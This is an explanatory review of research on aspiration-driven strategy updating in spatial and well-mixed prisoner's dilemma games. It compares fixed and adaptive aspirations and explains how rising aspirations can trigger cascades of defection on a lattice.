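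In every round, each of these eight defectors has a 1 in 4 chance of picking its cooperating neighbour, and a defector that does so almost certainly copies that neighbour. If it switches alone, it has only one cooperating neighbour, earns 1 and will probably return to defection soon. But if both defectors on the same side of the block switch in the same round, which has a chance of about 1 in 16, each has two cooperating neighbours and is satisfied, and the block grows from four cooperators to six. The original four are satisfied throughout, so the block can grow but never shrink.

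With a higher aspiration, the same block can lose a member as it starts to grow. Suppose A is 2.4 and b is 1.1. The four cooperators still earn 2, but now they are dissatisfied. At first they are unlikely to switch, because the defectors around them earn only 1.1. But when one of those defectors starts cooperating, the defector next to it touches two cooperators and earns 2.2, which is more than the 2 earned by the block member beside it. If that member picks this defector, it copies it with probability 0.88.

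At A = 1.6, the member would have been satisfied with a payoff of 2 and would never have looked at the defector's payoff. A moderate aspiration seems to help cooperators mainly by keeping them from copying a defector who happens to do better for a round or two, while defectors on the edge of a cluster stay dissatisfied and continue to copy cooperators.

### Starting from very few cooperators

Half the population cooperating is a generous start, so Liu and colleagues also tried placing a few cooperators in a lattice of defectors.

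| Starting cooperators | Payoff of each | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | Dies out at any A above 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1 | Survive without spreading if A is at most 1, otherwise die out |
| A block of four | 2 | Frozen if A is at most b; spreads if A is above b and at most 2; dies out if A is above 2 |
| Two adjacent full rows | 3 | Can hold their ground if A is at most 3, but spread freely only if A is at most 2 |

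Cooperators can come to outnumber defectors from a single block of four on a lattice of 10,000, which is impressive for a group that starts as 0.04% of the population. But Liu and colleagues' thresholds don't fully support their description of the rule's benefits as independent of the initial conditions. The four cooperators have to start next to one another, because scattered ones die out, and the aspiration has to lie between b and 2. The best setting in the first table, 2.4, is outside this range. It produced almost complete cooperation from a random start, where large clusters of cooperators already exist by chance, but it would wipe out a lone block of four.

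The opposite test places a block of four defectors in a lattice of cooperators. Each defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, while the cooperators around the block earn 3. If A is above 2b and at most 3, only the defectors are dissatisfied, and cooperation spreads into the block. This is possible only if b is below 1.5. If A is lower, both sides are satisfied and the defectors stay. If A is above 3, the cooperators are dissatisfied as well and eventually die out.

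Cooperation can spread from a small block only if the aspiration is between b and 2, and it can clear out a block of defectors only if the aspiration is between 2b and 3. These ranges don't overlap because b is greater than 1, so no fixed aspiration allows both. This helps explain why cooperation stopped at about 0.7 with A = 1.6. In principle, an aspiration that started in the lower range, rose into the upper one and stopped before 3 could do better than any fixed one, but an adaptive aspiration inside a cluster would keep rising towards 4.

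### Players who switch without looking at others

All of these results depend on copying, which players don't do under win-stay-lose-shift. Liu and colleagues note that two of them, Xiaojie Chen and Long Wang, studied a version of that rule in 2008 and also found that intermediate aspirations were best for cooperation, at least when temptation was small.

*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a much more general result. In its model, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its strategy, and the further its payoff falls below its aspiration, the more likely it is to switch. The network can have any structure, some pairs can interact more often than others, and each player can have its own fixed aspiration. Because players may have different numbers of neighbours, payoffs and aspirations from here on are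 averages per neighbour rather than totals from four neighbours.

The result applies under *weak selection*, which means that payoffs have only a slight influence on whether a player switches. In that case, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run only if

R + S > T + P

This condition doesn't depend on the network or the aspirations. To see why, suppose first that payoffs had no influence. Every player would switch at random and spend half its time cooperating, regardless of what its neighbours did. A cooperator would then meet cooperators and defectors equally often and earn (R + S)/2 on average, while a defector would earn (T + P)/2. If payoffs have a slight influence, players are a little more satisfied with whichever strategy earns more on average, and they stay with it a little longer. The shape of the network makes no difference because neighbours' strategies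 are still practically unrelated.

In games where each strategy is the best reply to itself, this is the classical condition of *risk dominance*. The risk-dominant strategy is the better choice against a partner who picks between the two strategies by tossing a coin.

No prisoner's dilemma meets the condition R + S > T + P, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S by definition. The weak version doesn't meet it either, since 1 + 0 is less than b + 0. Zhou and colleagues checked their formula in simulations with 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks, the last of which have a few players with very many neighbours and many players with few. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation passed one half when R reached 6, as predicted. At that point R is larger than T, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

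Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Individualised aspiration dynamics*, had already proved that the aspirations drop out of the condition for regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. They first showed that under weak selection, the condition for one strategy to be more common involves a weighted sum of the payoffs plus a weighted sum of the players' aspirations. They then considered a game in which every payoff is zero. The two strategies are identical in such a game, so neither can be more common, whatever the players aspire to. The weighted sum of aspirations must therefore be zero for every possible set of aspirations, which requires each weight to be zero. The weights don't depend on the payoffs, so they are zero in every other game as well.

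The result also does not depend on how individuals react to disappointment. Zhou and colleagues tested all 112 connected networks of six players, giving each player a different curve relating dissatisfaction to the probability of switching. The critical value of R did not change. When players copied others instead, even one player with an unusual curve could change it.

Copying also makes the network affect the outcome again under weak selection. *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* (Kroumi, 2020) analyses a rule close to win-stay-lose-learn, in which a player who gives up its strategy copies a neighbour, favouring successful ones. Suppose a cooperator pays a cost to give each neighbour a benefit, and cooperators and defectors have the same average aspiration. Kroumi's formulas imply that a single cooperator is then more likely to take over a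 population of defectors than the reverse if the ratio of benefit to cost is more than 1.5 times the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than six times the cost, and in a population where everyone meets everyone, no benefit is large enough.

### When defectors aspire to more

There is one way for cooperation to be favoured in the model of Zhou and colleagues, which is for players to aspire to more when they defect than when they cooperate. If cooperators have the aspiration A_C and defectors A_D, the condition becomes

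R + S > T + P − 2(A_D − A_C)

The outcome now depends on how far each strategy's average payoff lies above or below its own aspiration. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a defector earns 3 on average and a cooperator 1.5. If defectors' aspirations are more than 1.5 higher than cooperators', players are more disappointed by defection than by cooperation, and they spend more of their time cooperating. This again holds on any network.

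Kroumi found the same tendency among players who copy. Raising defectors' average aspiration made cooperation more likely to take over, and raising cooperators' average aspiration made it less likely. Something related happens on Liu and colleagues' lattice, although all players there have the same aspiration. Clustering gives cooperators on the edge of a cluster higher payoffs than the defectors facing them, so the defectors are the dissatisfied ones. Under weak selection there are no clusters, so the difference in satisfaction has to come from the aspirations themselves.

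It is less clear how realistic such a difference would be. Defectors might well get used to higher payoffs, but if each strategy's aspiration equalled its average payoff, the difference in the example would be exactly 1.5, and neither strategy would be favoured. In the model, a player's aspiration also has to change at the same moment as its strategy. An aspiration that adapts slowly would carry over from one strategy to the other, so a player who switches often would have almost the same aspiration for both.

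### What weak selection leaves out

A strategy is "favoured" if its frequency is above one half, and under weak selection the difference is tiny. With the payoffs above, equal aspirations, the usual S-shaped switching curve and the selection strength of 0.01 that Zhou and colleagues used in their simulations, the formula gives a cooperation level of 49.8%. The theorem identifies the more common strategy under a wide range of conditions, but it doesn't imply that defectors take over.

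Weak selection also excludes most of what made aspirations interesting on the lattice. A player far below its aspiration switches only slightly more often than one far above it. Without a sharp line between satisfied and dissatisfied players, there are no thresholds, frozen patterns or protection for satisfied cooperators. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply once payoffs strongly affect decisions. They defend weak selection partly by arguing that it may be the only case that can be solved exactly on irregular networks.

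### Strict players in a well-mixed population

Players at the other extreme always switch when dissatisfied and never when satisfied. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) studies them in a large well-mixed population, where everyone plays everyone. All players share one fixed aspiration A and reconsider their strategy at random times. The payoffs are T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

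If p is the fraction of cooperators, a cooperator earns 1.5p − 0.5 and a defector earns 1.5p. Defectors always earn 0.5 more, so as p falls, cooperators become dissatisfied first. Suppose that A is 0.6:

- If p is above 0.73, everyone is satisfied and the population is frozen.
- If p is between 0.4 and 0.73, only cooperators are dissatisfied. They turn into defectors, and p falls.
- If p is below 0.4, everyone is dissatisfied. There are more defectors than cooperators, so more players switch to cooperation than away from it, and p rises.

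When the aspiration level A is 0.6, the population settles at a cooperation level of p = 0.4 unless it starts above p = 0.73. The same reasoning gives a cooperation level of 2A/3 for any aspiration between 0 and 0.75, so cooperation rises with aspiration in this range. Above 0.75, the cooperation level stays at one half unless the population starts with enough cooperators to satisfy everyone.

The effect of raising a fixed aspiration depends heavily on how many players cooperate at the start. If half of them do, cooperation stays frozen at 0.5 for any aspiration up to 0.25. Just above 0.25, all the cooperators become dissatisfied, and cooperation drops to about 0.17 before climbing back to 0.5 as the aspiration rises further. If the starting level is 0.9, cooperation doesn't drop until the aspiration reaches 0.85.

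Frozen states strictly exist only when players never make mistakes. With a little noise, satisfied players occasionally switch too, and the population eventually escapes to a lower cooperation level that doesn't depend on where it started. In the simulations of Aguilar-Janita and colleagues, this could take a very long time. After about 200 rounds, which they consider comparable to an experiment with people, the results were still close to those without noise. An experiment could therefore end long before its players reach the long-run state that the theory predicts.

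### Strict players on a network

A follow-up, Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks with aspiration-driven players*, places the same players on networks. A player's payoff now depends on its own few neighbours, and this brings back the thresholds familiar from the lattice. With four neighbours and the payoffs above, there are ten possible averages:

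| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each time the rising common aspiration passes one of these values in the cooperators' column, some cooperators become dissatisfied and defect, so cooperation drops. When it passes one in the defectors' column, some defectors become dissatisfied and try cooperating, so cooperation jumps up. In simulations with 500 players, the jumps occurred at the predicted aspirations. If players have different numbers of neighbours, there are many more possible averages, and many small jumps replace the few large ones.

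Aguilar-Janita and colleagues classify the outcomes by how many players are satisfied:

- **Full satisfaction.** Nobody changes strategy, and the network is frozen. Below an aspiration of −0.5 this is true from the start. Just above −0.5, only cooperators without cooperating neighbours defect. In a population that starts half cooperative and has four neighbours each, they make up about 3% of all players, the same loss as on Liu and colleagues' lattice at their aspiration of 0.8.
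- **Partial satisfaction.** Once the aspiration is above 0, a player whose neighbours all defect is dissatisfied with either strategy. It earns −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it alternates between the two for as long as its neighbours keep defecting. The network usually never comes to rest.
- **Full dissatisfaction.** Above 1.5, no payoff is good enough, and everyone switches at every opportunity.

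These results differ sharply from those under weak selection. The number of neighbours now determines where the jumps occur, and the population's starting point can determine where it ends up. At intermediate aspirations, cooperation was also sometimes higher when all players updated at once than when they updated one at a time.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of the players cooperate at first, everyone has four neighbours and A is 0.2. About two-thirds of the defectors have no cooperating neighbour and are dissatisfied. If everyone updates at once, these defectors all switch, and the cooperation level rises to about 60% in one round. Many of the new cooperators then have at least two cooperating neighbours, which is enough to satisfy them. If players instead update one at a time, the first defector to switch becomes a cooperating neighbour for the defectors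 around it. This gives each of them at least 0.375, so they are satisfied and keep defecting.

In experiments, people usually decide simultaneously, but Aguilar-Janita and colleagues think separate decisions may be more natural where nobody is coordinating the players. The high cooperation levels in this model may therefore be partly due to how rounds are organised.

Full cooperation also cannot recover by itself from a single mistaken defection, whatever common aspiration the players have. The defector would have to be dissatisfied with T while the cooperators were satisfied with R. The aspiration would therefore have to be above T and at most R, which is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma because T is greater than R. If the aspiration is low enough for the defector's neighbours to tolerate the loss, the defector keeps defecting; otherwise, the neighbours start defecting too. Two Pavlov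 players recover from such a mistake because the victim's retaliation quickly lowers the defector's payoff. On a network, the defector can keep exploiting several neighbours who all earn enough not to react.

### Cooperation without satisfaction

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues concluded from the well-mixed model that higher aspirations generally promote cooperation. The numbers support this, although raising the aspiration never makes cooperating satisfactory. In the example with A = 0.6, the population settles at 40% cooperators, each earning 0.1. Every cooperator is dissatisfied and will defect the next time it reconsiders. The level stays at 40% only because dissatisfied defectors keep switching to cooperation and replacing them. A higher aspiration increases cooperation by making defectors give up defecting sooner.

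When aspirations are very high, no player is ever satisfied, so each one switches strategy at every update. If players update one at a time, about half of them are cooperating at any moment. If they update together, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has 10% in the next round, 90% in the one after that, and so on. The average over time is one half in either case, and it would be one half in any game whose payoffs are all below the aspiration, because players switch regardless of what they earn.

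Populations with the same average level of cooperation can behave very differently. On Liu and colleagues' lattice, half the players also cooperate when the aspiration is 0, but everyone is satisfied and nobody changes strategy. A high cooperation level together with a high share of satisfied players is a better sign that a fixed aspiration supports cooperation. The lattice has both when A = 2.4 and b is below 1.2, in a model where dissatisfied players copy their neighbours.

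## How do rising aspirations set off a cascade of defection?

In Liu and colleagues' lattice model, almost every player ended up cooperating when aspirations were fixed at 2.4 and temptation was low. When Shi and colleagues let aspirations adapt from the same starting level, almost nobody ended up cooperating. Cooperators who have got used to high payoffs no longer tolerate even one defecting neighbour, so a disturbance from one player can spread across the whole lattice.

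### Three outcomes and a paradox

Shi and colleagues kept the win-stay-lose-learn rule, with K = 0.1 and h = 0.01. Half the players on their 100 by 100 lattice, placed at random, started as cooperators, and every player started with the same aspiration. In each round, all players updated their strategies and aspirations at the same time. Shi and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 100,000 rounds each for every combination of temptation and starting aspiration.

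The outcome depended mainly on the starting aspiration, A:

| Starting aspiration (A) | Name of the regime | Cooperation level |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Stable coexistence | 0.5 at A = 0 and 0.47 at A = 0.8, for any b |
| Above 1 and up to 2 | Dependent coexistence | At A = 1.6, almost 0 if b is below 1.6 and above 0.2 if b is higher |
| Above 2 | Defection explosion | Almost 0 at A = 2.4 and above, for any b above 1 |

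The first row matches the results for fixed aspirations. The second row is more surprising, because a higher temptation should make cooperation harder to sustain. In that row, cooperators die out when the temptation is below their starting aspiration and partly survive when it is at least as high. With an aspiration fixed at 1.6, cooperation instead drops once the temptation b reaches 1.6.

### How contentment uses up slack

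As long as a player's payoff stays the same, its slack (the loss it can bear before it becomes dissatisfied) shrinks by a share h in every round:

slack after t rounds = starting slack × (1 − h)^t

If h = 0.01 and a cooperator in the middle of a cluster starts with an aspiration of 1.6, it stops tolerating two defecting neighbours after 19 rounds and even one after 88. These waiting times follow from the formula, though Shi and colleagues don't give them.

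Cooperators at the edge of a cluster have less slack to begin with:

| Steady payoff | Slack at the start | Rounds until losing one more cooperating neighbour is too much | Rounds until losing two more is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 88 | 19 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 34 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The waiting times are roughly proportional to 1/h. At h = 0.05, a cooperator earning 4 stops tolerating two defectors after 4 rounds and one defector after 18. Slower adaptation only delays this loss of tolerance. A cooperator's payoff can only fall in steps of 1, and any cooperator whose payoff stays constant for long enough eventually cannot tolerate a loss of even 1.

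A player whose payoff falls below its aspiration stays dissatisfied for as long as the new payoff holds steady, because its aspiration falls toward that payoff without reaching it. Suppose a cooperator with an aspiration of 3.9 drops from a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 3. Its aspiration is 3.33 after 100 rounds and 3.04 after 300, still above 3, so it reconsiders its strategy in every round. A payoff of 3 can satisfy it again only after it has earned less than 3 for a while. Although the formula is the same for gains and losses, a steady payoff never changes whether a player is satisfied.

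Losing slack doesn't harm cooperation as long as nobody's payoff falls, which is why cooperation survives when the starting aspiration is 1 or less. At A = 0.8, a few isolated cooperators switch to defection almost immediately, just as they do with a fixed aspiration. After that, nobody changes strategy, so payoffs stay constant and rising aspirations have no effect. A cascade requires both players who have lost their slack and someone nearby who keeps changing strategy.

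### A boom before the collapse

With a starting aspiration of 1.6 and b = 1.2, cooperators do well for about 100 rounds. Shi and colleagues follow the lattice through four stages:

1. At the start, every player with fewer than two cooperating neighbours is dissatisfied. Defectors earn more on average, so they spread quickly, and cooperators survive only where they happen to form clusters.
2. By round 10, the defectors next to these clusters are dissatisfied and earn less than the cooperators they touch. They begin to copy them, and the clusters grow.
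3. By round 100, cooperation has reached its peak. At the edges of the clusters, however, aspirations have risen above 2, so cooperators with two defecting neighbours are no longer satisfied. Players along the edges now go back and forth between cooperation and defection.
4. By round 200, defectors have begun to enter the clusters. Cooperators there have aspirations close to 4, and one defecting neighbour is enough to make them dissatisfied. Defectors soon occupy almost the whole lattice.

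Researchers who study network reciprocity call the first stage the *enduring* period and the second the *expanding* period. In many lattice models, cooperation is essentially secure once cooperators have survived the first period and expanded in the second. In this model, the expansion leads to the collapse, because it gives more players four cooperating neighbours, and those players' aspirations rise highest. The timing fits the slack formula well. Cooperation peaks around round 100, and a cooperator that has earned 4 from the beginning loses its tolerance of a single defector in round 88.

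Just before the collapse, the lattice contains more cooperators than at any earlier point, and those inside the clusters are satisfied. The usual measures, the cooperation level and the share of satisfied players, would not reveal the problem because they don't show how far satisfied players' payoffs exceed their aspirations.

### A chain that starts with one player

To find out what sets off the collapse, Shi and colleagues examined a lattice where everyone cooperates except three of player X's four neighbours. The starting aspiration is again 1.6, and b is 1.2.

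X earns 1 if it cooperates and 1.2 if it defects. Both are below 1.6, so it keeps reconsidering. It has both cooperating and defecting neighbours to copy, so it switches back and forth between the two strategies. Shi and colleagues call such a player an *Infector*. In the following table, Y is one of the three defectors next to X, and Z is a cooperator next to Y.

| Player | Neighbours | Payoffs | When it becomes unsettled |
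|---|---|---|---|
| X | Three defectors, one cooperator | 1 if it cooperates, 1.2 if it defects | At once |
| Y | X and three cooperators | 4.8 if X cooperates, 3.6 if X defects | When its aspiration passes 3.6 |
| Z | Y and three cooperators | 4 if Y cooperates, 3 if Y defects | When its aspiration passes 3 |
| Cooperators beyond Z | Four cooperators | 4, or 3 once a neighbour defects | As soon as a neighbour defects |

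At first Y is a contented defector, since even its lower payoff of 3.6 is far above its aspiration. But whenever X cooperates, Y earns 4.8, and this pulls its aspiration above 3.6. From then on, Y is dissatisfied whenever X defects. If it then copies one of its three cooperating neighbours, it earns only 3 and is still dissatisfied, so Y has become an Infector as well.

Z now goes through the same process. It used to earn 3 in every round, so its aspiration has risen to just below 3. When Y cooperates, Z earns 4. If this begins in round 300, Z's aspiration passes 3 after only seven rounds. When Y returns to defection, Z is dissatisfied and has a defecting neighbor that earns more, so it may soon defect too. The cooperators beyond Z, which Shi and colleagues call *High-risk cooperators*, have earned 4 for hundreds of rounds and aspire to almost 4. When Z defects, their payoffs drop to 3 and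 they become dissatisfied. Each one that defects has the same effect on the cooperators behind it.

A dissatisfied player can copy either a cooperator or a defector, so dissatisfaction alone doesn't explain why defectors win. But once aspirations are so high that hardly anyone is satisfied, the lattice behaves much like the older copying model. Liu and colleagues put the highest temptation cooperators can withstand there at 1.05, so 1.2 is too high.

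### Does the first player settle down too soon?

The chain depends on X switching strategies for long enough. X's aspiration also adapts, and it falls because X earns only 1 or 1.2. Once it drops below 1.2, defecting satisfies X, which then stops switching. If that happened before Y's aspiration passed 3.6, the disturbance would spread no further.

A short calculation, which goes beyond what Shi and colleagues report, shows that Y gets there first. All of X's neighbours earn much more than X does, so X almost always copies whichever one it picks. One neighbour in four cooperates, so X cooperates in about a quarter of all rounds. Let g be (1 − h)^t, the share of a starting aspiration that is left after t rounds, and let c be a running average of how often X has cooperated, with the same weights as an aspiration. Then

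Y's aspiration = 1.6g + 3.6(1 − g) + 1.2c

X's aspiration = 1.6g + 1.2(1 − g) − 0.2c

Y's aspiration is above 3.6 when the ratio of c to g is more than 1.67, and X's is below 1.2 when the ratio is more than 2. The ratio never falls, so Y reaches its threshold first, after about 200 rounds on average, while X settles after about 220.

Once X has settled on defection, Y earns 3.6 every round but aspires to slightly more, so it stays dissatisfied under the rule for disappointed players. Shi and colleagues write that Y will easily become a cooperator because it has three cooperating neighbours. With K = 0.1, this probably takes longer than "easily" suggests, since those neighbours earn at most 3, and a player earning 3.6 copies one earning 3 only about once in 400 tries. But all three defectors around X are in the same position, and a few hundred rounds are a small part of a 100,000-round simulation.

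The margin between X and Y is narrow and depends on the temptation, b. At b = 1.3, Y's aspiration must exceed 3.9, which requires c > 1.77g, while X settles once c > g. X therefore stops changing first, everyone around it is satisfied, and the lattice freezes with nearly all its cooperators remaining. By this calculation, the switch comes at about b = 1.22.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at every temptation below 1.6 to players like X. A single X doesn't seem to be enough in the upper part of this range, but their simulations started with half the players defecting. In such a mixture, a quarter of all players, or 2,500 on this lattice, have exactly three defecting neighbours. Many of them are close enough to disturb one another, which may keep the cascade going at higher temptations.

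### Why a higher temptation can save cooperators

If b is 1.7 and the starting aspiration is still 1.6, X earns 1.7 by defecting. This satisfies X, so it changes strategy at most once. Its neighbours' payoffs therefore fall at most once, in the first few rounds, when the neighbours still have most of their slack. After that, payoffs are constant and aspirations can rise without any effect.

Cooperators survive in the clusters that formed at the beginning, but these clusters can't grow. The higher temptation protects cooperators only by keeping the defectors around them satisfied, and satisfied defectors have no reason to copy anyone. Cooperation therefore stays at the level left by the enduring period, just over 0.2, which is less than half of its starting level.

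Shi and colleagues conclude that, for starting aspirations between 1 and 2, cooperators survive when b is at least A. Their later work suggests that this condition doesn't guarantee their survival. In *Effects of Dynamic-Win-Stay-Lose-Learn model with voluntary participation in social dilemma*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) added *loners*, who refuse to play and receive a small fixed payoff, and raised h to 0.05. In one simulation they set both A and b to 1.6 and started with 90% cooperators, 9% defectors and 1% loners. The loners soon died out, which left the ordinary two-strategy game. Defectors then took over the whole lattice, even though b was equal to A.

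One likely reason is that the condition compares the temptation with the starting aspiration, which is out of date after the first round. In this simulation, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 3.2 in the first round, and its aspiration rises from 1.6 to 1.68. If one of those neighbours then defects, the remaining payoff of 1.6 no longer satisfies it, so it starts to reconsider even though b is equal to A. The large number of cooperators may have made things worse, because most players had high payoffs from the start, which quickly raised their aspirations. At b = 1.7 and h = 0.01, it would take six rounds for a payoff of 1.7 to become too little for the same defector, and by then most of the early changes are over.

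### Starting aspirations above 2

At a starting aspiration of 2.4, a cooperator with two defecting neighbours is dissatisfied from the beginning, but Shi and colleagues found that one unsettled player is no longer enough to start a cascade. If b is 1.7, this cooperator switches to defection, earns 3.4 and is satisfied. A player with three defecting neighbours at first switches back and forth between cooperating, which earns it 1, and defecting, which earns it 1.7. After roughly 160 rounds its aspiration falls below 1.7, and it settles on defection.

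A cascade in this range has to start from a group. In Shi and colleagues' example for b = 1.7, two cooperators are dissatisfied at first. When one of them defects, two more players become dissatisfied, and eventually nine players are switching back and forth. This keeps changing the payoffs of the cooperators around them, whose aspirations rise above 3. The next time a neighbor of one of these cooperators defects, that cooperator becomes dissatisfied too, and the cascade continues through cooperators with aspirations of almost 4.

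The group has to stay unsettled long enough for the surrounding players' aspirations to rise from 2.4 to 3. Even a cooperator that earned 4 in every round would need 47 rounds to raise its aspiration that far, and one whose payoff keeps dropping to 3 needs longer. When Shi and colleagues tried the same group with b = 1.2, all nine players usually became satisfied at the same time, before the surrounding aspirations reached 3, and the lattice stopped changing.

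A slightly larger group does start a cascade at b = 1.2. The preprint of the study, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, shows where its four defectors (D) stand among the cooperators (C):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | D | C | C | C |
| Row 2 | C | C, dissatisfied | D | C |
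| Row 3 | C | D | C, dissatisfied | C |
| Row 4 | C | C | C | D |

No two defectors are next to each other, so each earns 4.8, the most any player can earn at this temptation. The two cooperators in the middle each have two defecting neighbours and earn 2. If the one in row 2 defects, the cooperators above it and to its left will also each have two defecting neighbours, the new defector and the one in the corner. The two outer defectors therefore help the disturbance spread from the middle to all sixteen players, and with more players involved, it takes longer until all of them happen to be satisfied at once.

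Four defectors are 0.04% of the lattice. They have to be in the right places, but a mixture with 50% defectors contains many such groups, which explains why cooperators hardly ever survived from a random start at A = 2.4.

If the starting aspiration is above 3, a single defector can start the cascade. Each of its four neighbours earns 3 and is dissatisfied immediately. Each has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the defector, who earns at least 4, and then almost certainly copies it. The chance that at least one of the four switches in the first round is about 68%. In a simulation with A = 3.2 and b = 1.2, defection eventually took over the lattice from one defector among 9,999 cooperators. Adaptation has little to do with this result, since cooperators with a fixed aspiration of 3.2 are just as dissatisfied from the first round.

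### How many defectors can cooperation survive?

Shi and colleagues also varied the starting share of cooperators at A = 1.6 and b = 1.2, running 100 simulations for each share. Cooperators died out when their starting share was 95% or less. They survived in some simulations when it was above 95%, and in all simulations only when it was above 99%.

These limits agree closely with the idea that one player with three defecting neighbours is enough to start a cascade at this temptation. Suppose a share d of the players are defectors in random positions. A player has exactly three defecting neighbours with probability 4d³(1 − d), because any one of the four can be the cooperator. On a lattice of 10,000, the expected number of such players is

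10,000 × 4d³(1 − d)

If they occur independently of one another, which is nearly true when defectors are rare, the chance that the lattice contains none follows from the expected number:

| Defectors at the start | Expected players with three defecting neighbours | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 73% |
| 3% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 4% | 2.5 | 9% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 1% |

About one simulation in a hundred should escape a cascade with 5% defectors, and about 96 in a hundred should with 1%. The simulations gave almost the same limits. Shi and colleagues make the first half of this argument when they note that such a player almost certainly exists if defectors exceed 5%. The agreement at both limits is good evidence for their explanation at b = 1.2, but they didn't repeat the experiment at other temptation values. If a lone X settles down in time at b = 1.3, cooperators there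 should survive with noticeably more than 5% defectors.

The formula also implies that the limits of 95% and 99% apply only to a lattice of this size. One trigger is enough to set off the cascade in a lattice of any size, because cooperators everywhere else by then expect almost 4. A larger lattice has more places where three defectors can be next to the same player, so it takes a smaller share of defectors to produce a trigger. With 1% defectors, a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000 has about four triggers on average, and only about one in fifty such lattices would have none. The share that gives a fixed number of triggers is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of players, so a hundred times as many players reduce it by a factor of about 4.6, from 5% to roughly 1.1%.

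A similar result holds for a simpler process called *bootstrap percolation*. Each site on a square lattice starts out active with probability p, and an inactive site becomes permanently active once at least two of its four neighbours are active. Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, proved that on a large L by L square where few sites start out active, activity almost certainly fills the square if p × log L is above π²/18 (about 0.55) and almost certainly doesn't if it is below. The critical share of initially active sites therefore shrinks towards zero as the square grows. Rare seeds are again the cause, since a cluster that reaches a certain size will almost surely keep growing, and a larger square has more places for one to form.

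As the lattice grows, the threshold in Holroyd's theorem falls much more slowly than the one on Shi and colleagues' lattice. Squaring the side length from 100 to 10,000 only halves Holroyd's threshold, but it divides the one in the trigger formula by about 22. Bootstrap percolation needs a large seed when active sites are rare, whereas three defectors around one player are always enough for a trigger. The rules also differ because a site in bootstrap percolation always needs two active neighbours, while a cooperator with adaptive aspirations becomes easier to unsettle over time.

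Simulations on a single lattice size can easily miss such effects. Holroyd notes that earlier simulations, on lattices with sides of up to 28,800, had put the constant at about 0.245, less than half its true value. *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a game in which players can contribute to a common pool, take from it without contributing, or opt out. At one setting, defectors died out on a lattice of 40,000 players, although all three strategies coexist on a lattice of 4 million. The results barely changed between 2,500 and 640,000 players, which made the wrong outcome look reliable.

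Shen and colleagues recommend rare mutations as a remedy, with players occasionally switching to another strategy at random. In their game, a mutation rate of one in a million brought back strategies that had died out by chance and made the smaller lattice behave like the large one. On Shi and colleagues' lattice, the same rate would probably destroy the cooperation that survives. With 10,000 players, it would produce one mutation every 100 rounds, or about 1,000 in a full simulation. After the first few hundred rounds, most surviving cooperators have aspirations well above 3, so a single mutant defector would affect them as the lone defector affected cooperators in the simulation at A = 3.2. Cooperators who start as more than 99% of the population survive for 100,000 rounds because, in this model, satisfied players never defect by mistake.

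## Is an adaptive aspiration worse than the same aspiration held fixed?

On a square lattice where players can only cooperate or defect, an adaptive aspiration leads to about the same amount of cooperation as one fixed at the same starting value, or far less. Adaptation increases cooperation in a version of the game where players may also refuse to play. The collapse of cooperation in the two-strategy game seems to depend on players copying each other. Players who learn from their own payoffs also cooperate less when their aspirations adapt, but they don't stop cooperating.

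### The two lattice models side by side

Liu and colleagues held every player's aspiration at A, while Shi and colleagues started everyone at A and then let aspirations adapt with h = 0.01. The aspirations in this table are total payoffs from four neighbours:

| Aspiration at the start (A) | Temptation (b) | Cooperation level, fixed | Cooperation level, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
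| 0.8 | Any | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 | Below 1.6 | About 0.7 | Almost 0 |
| 1.6 | Above 1.6 | Low, probably about 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
| 2.4 | Up to 1.2 | Close to 1 | Almost 0 |
| 3.2 | Above 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Liu and colleagues describe cooperation under fixed aspirations in that range only as low, so the estimate of 0.2 comes from a short calculation. When A is 1.6 and b is higher, a single cooperating neighbour satisfies a defector, so no defector ever becomes a cooperator. Cooperators with fewer than two cooperating neighbours become defectors until every remaining cooperator has at least two. Any complete two-by-two block of cooperators survives, and in a random half-and-half mixture 18.6% of all players belong to such a block. Larger rings of cooperators and the chains between them also survive, so the final level of cooperation should be slightly higher. Shi and colleagues found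 about the same level with adaptive aspirations, so adaptation probably doesn't reduce cooperation here.

These two studies can be compared more cleanly than most. With h = 0, the adaptive model becomes the fixed one. Both studies used the same payoffs and noise, started with a random half of the players cooperating, and updated all players at once. Their results also agree at A = 0.8 and A = 3.2, where adaptation should make little difference, so an unnoticed difference between the two programs is unlikely to explain the large gaps at A = 1.6 and A = 2.4.

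The two studies differ more in their robustness checks. Liu and colleagues' results held for other lattice sizes and orders of updating, while Shi and colleagues report results only for a lattice with a side of 100 and simultaneous updating. A larger lattice would only make a cascade more likely in their model. The effect of updating order is harder to judge. Some disturbances on their lattice died out only because all the unsettled players happened to be satisfied in the same round, which could become more or less likely if players took turns.

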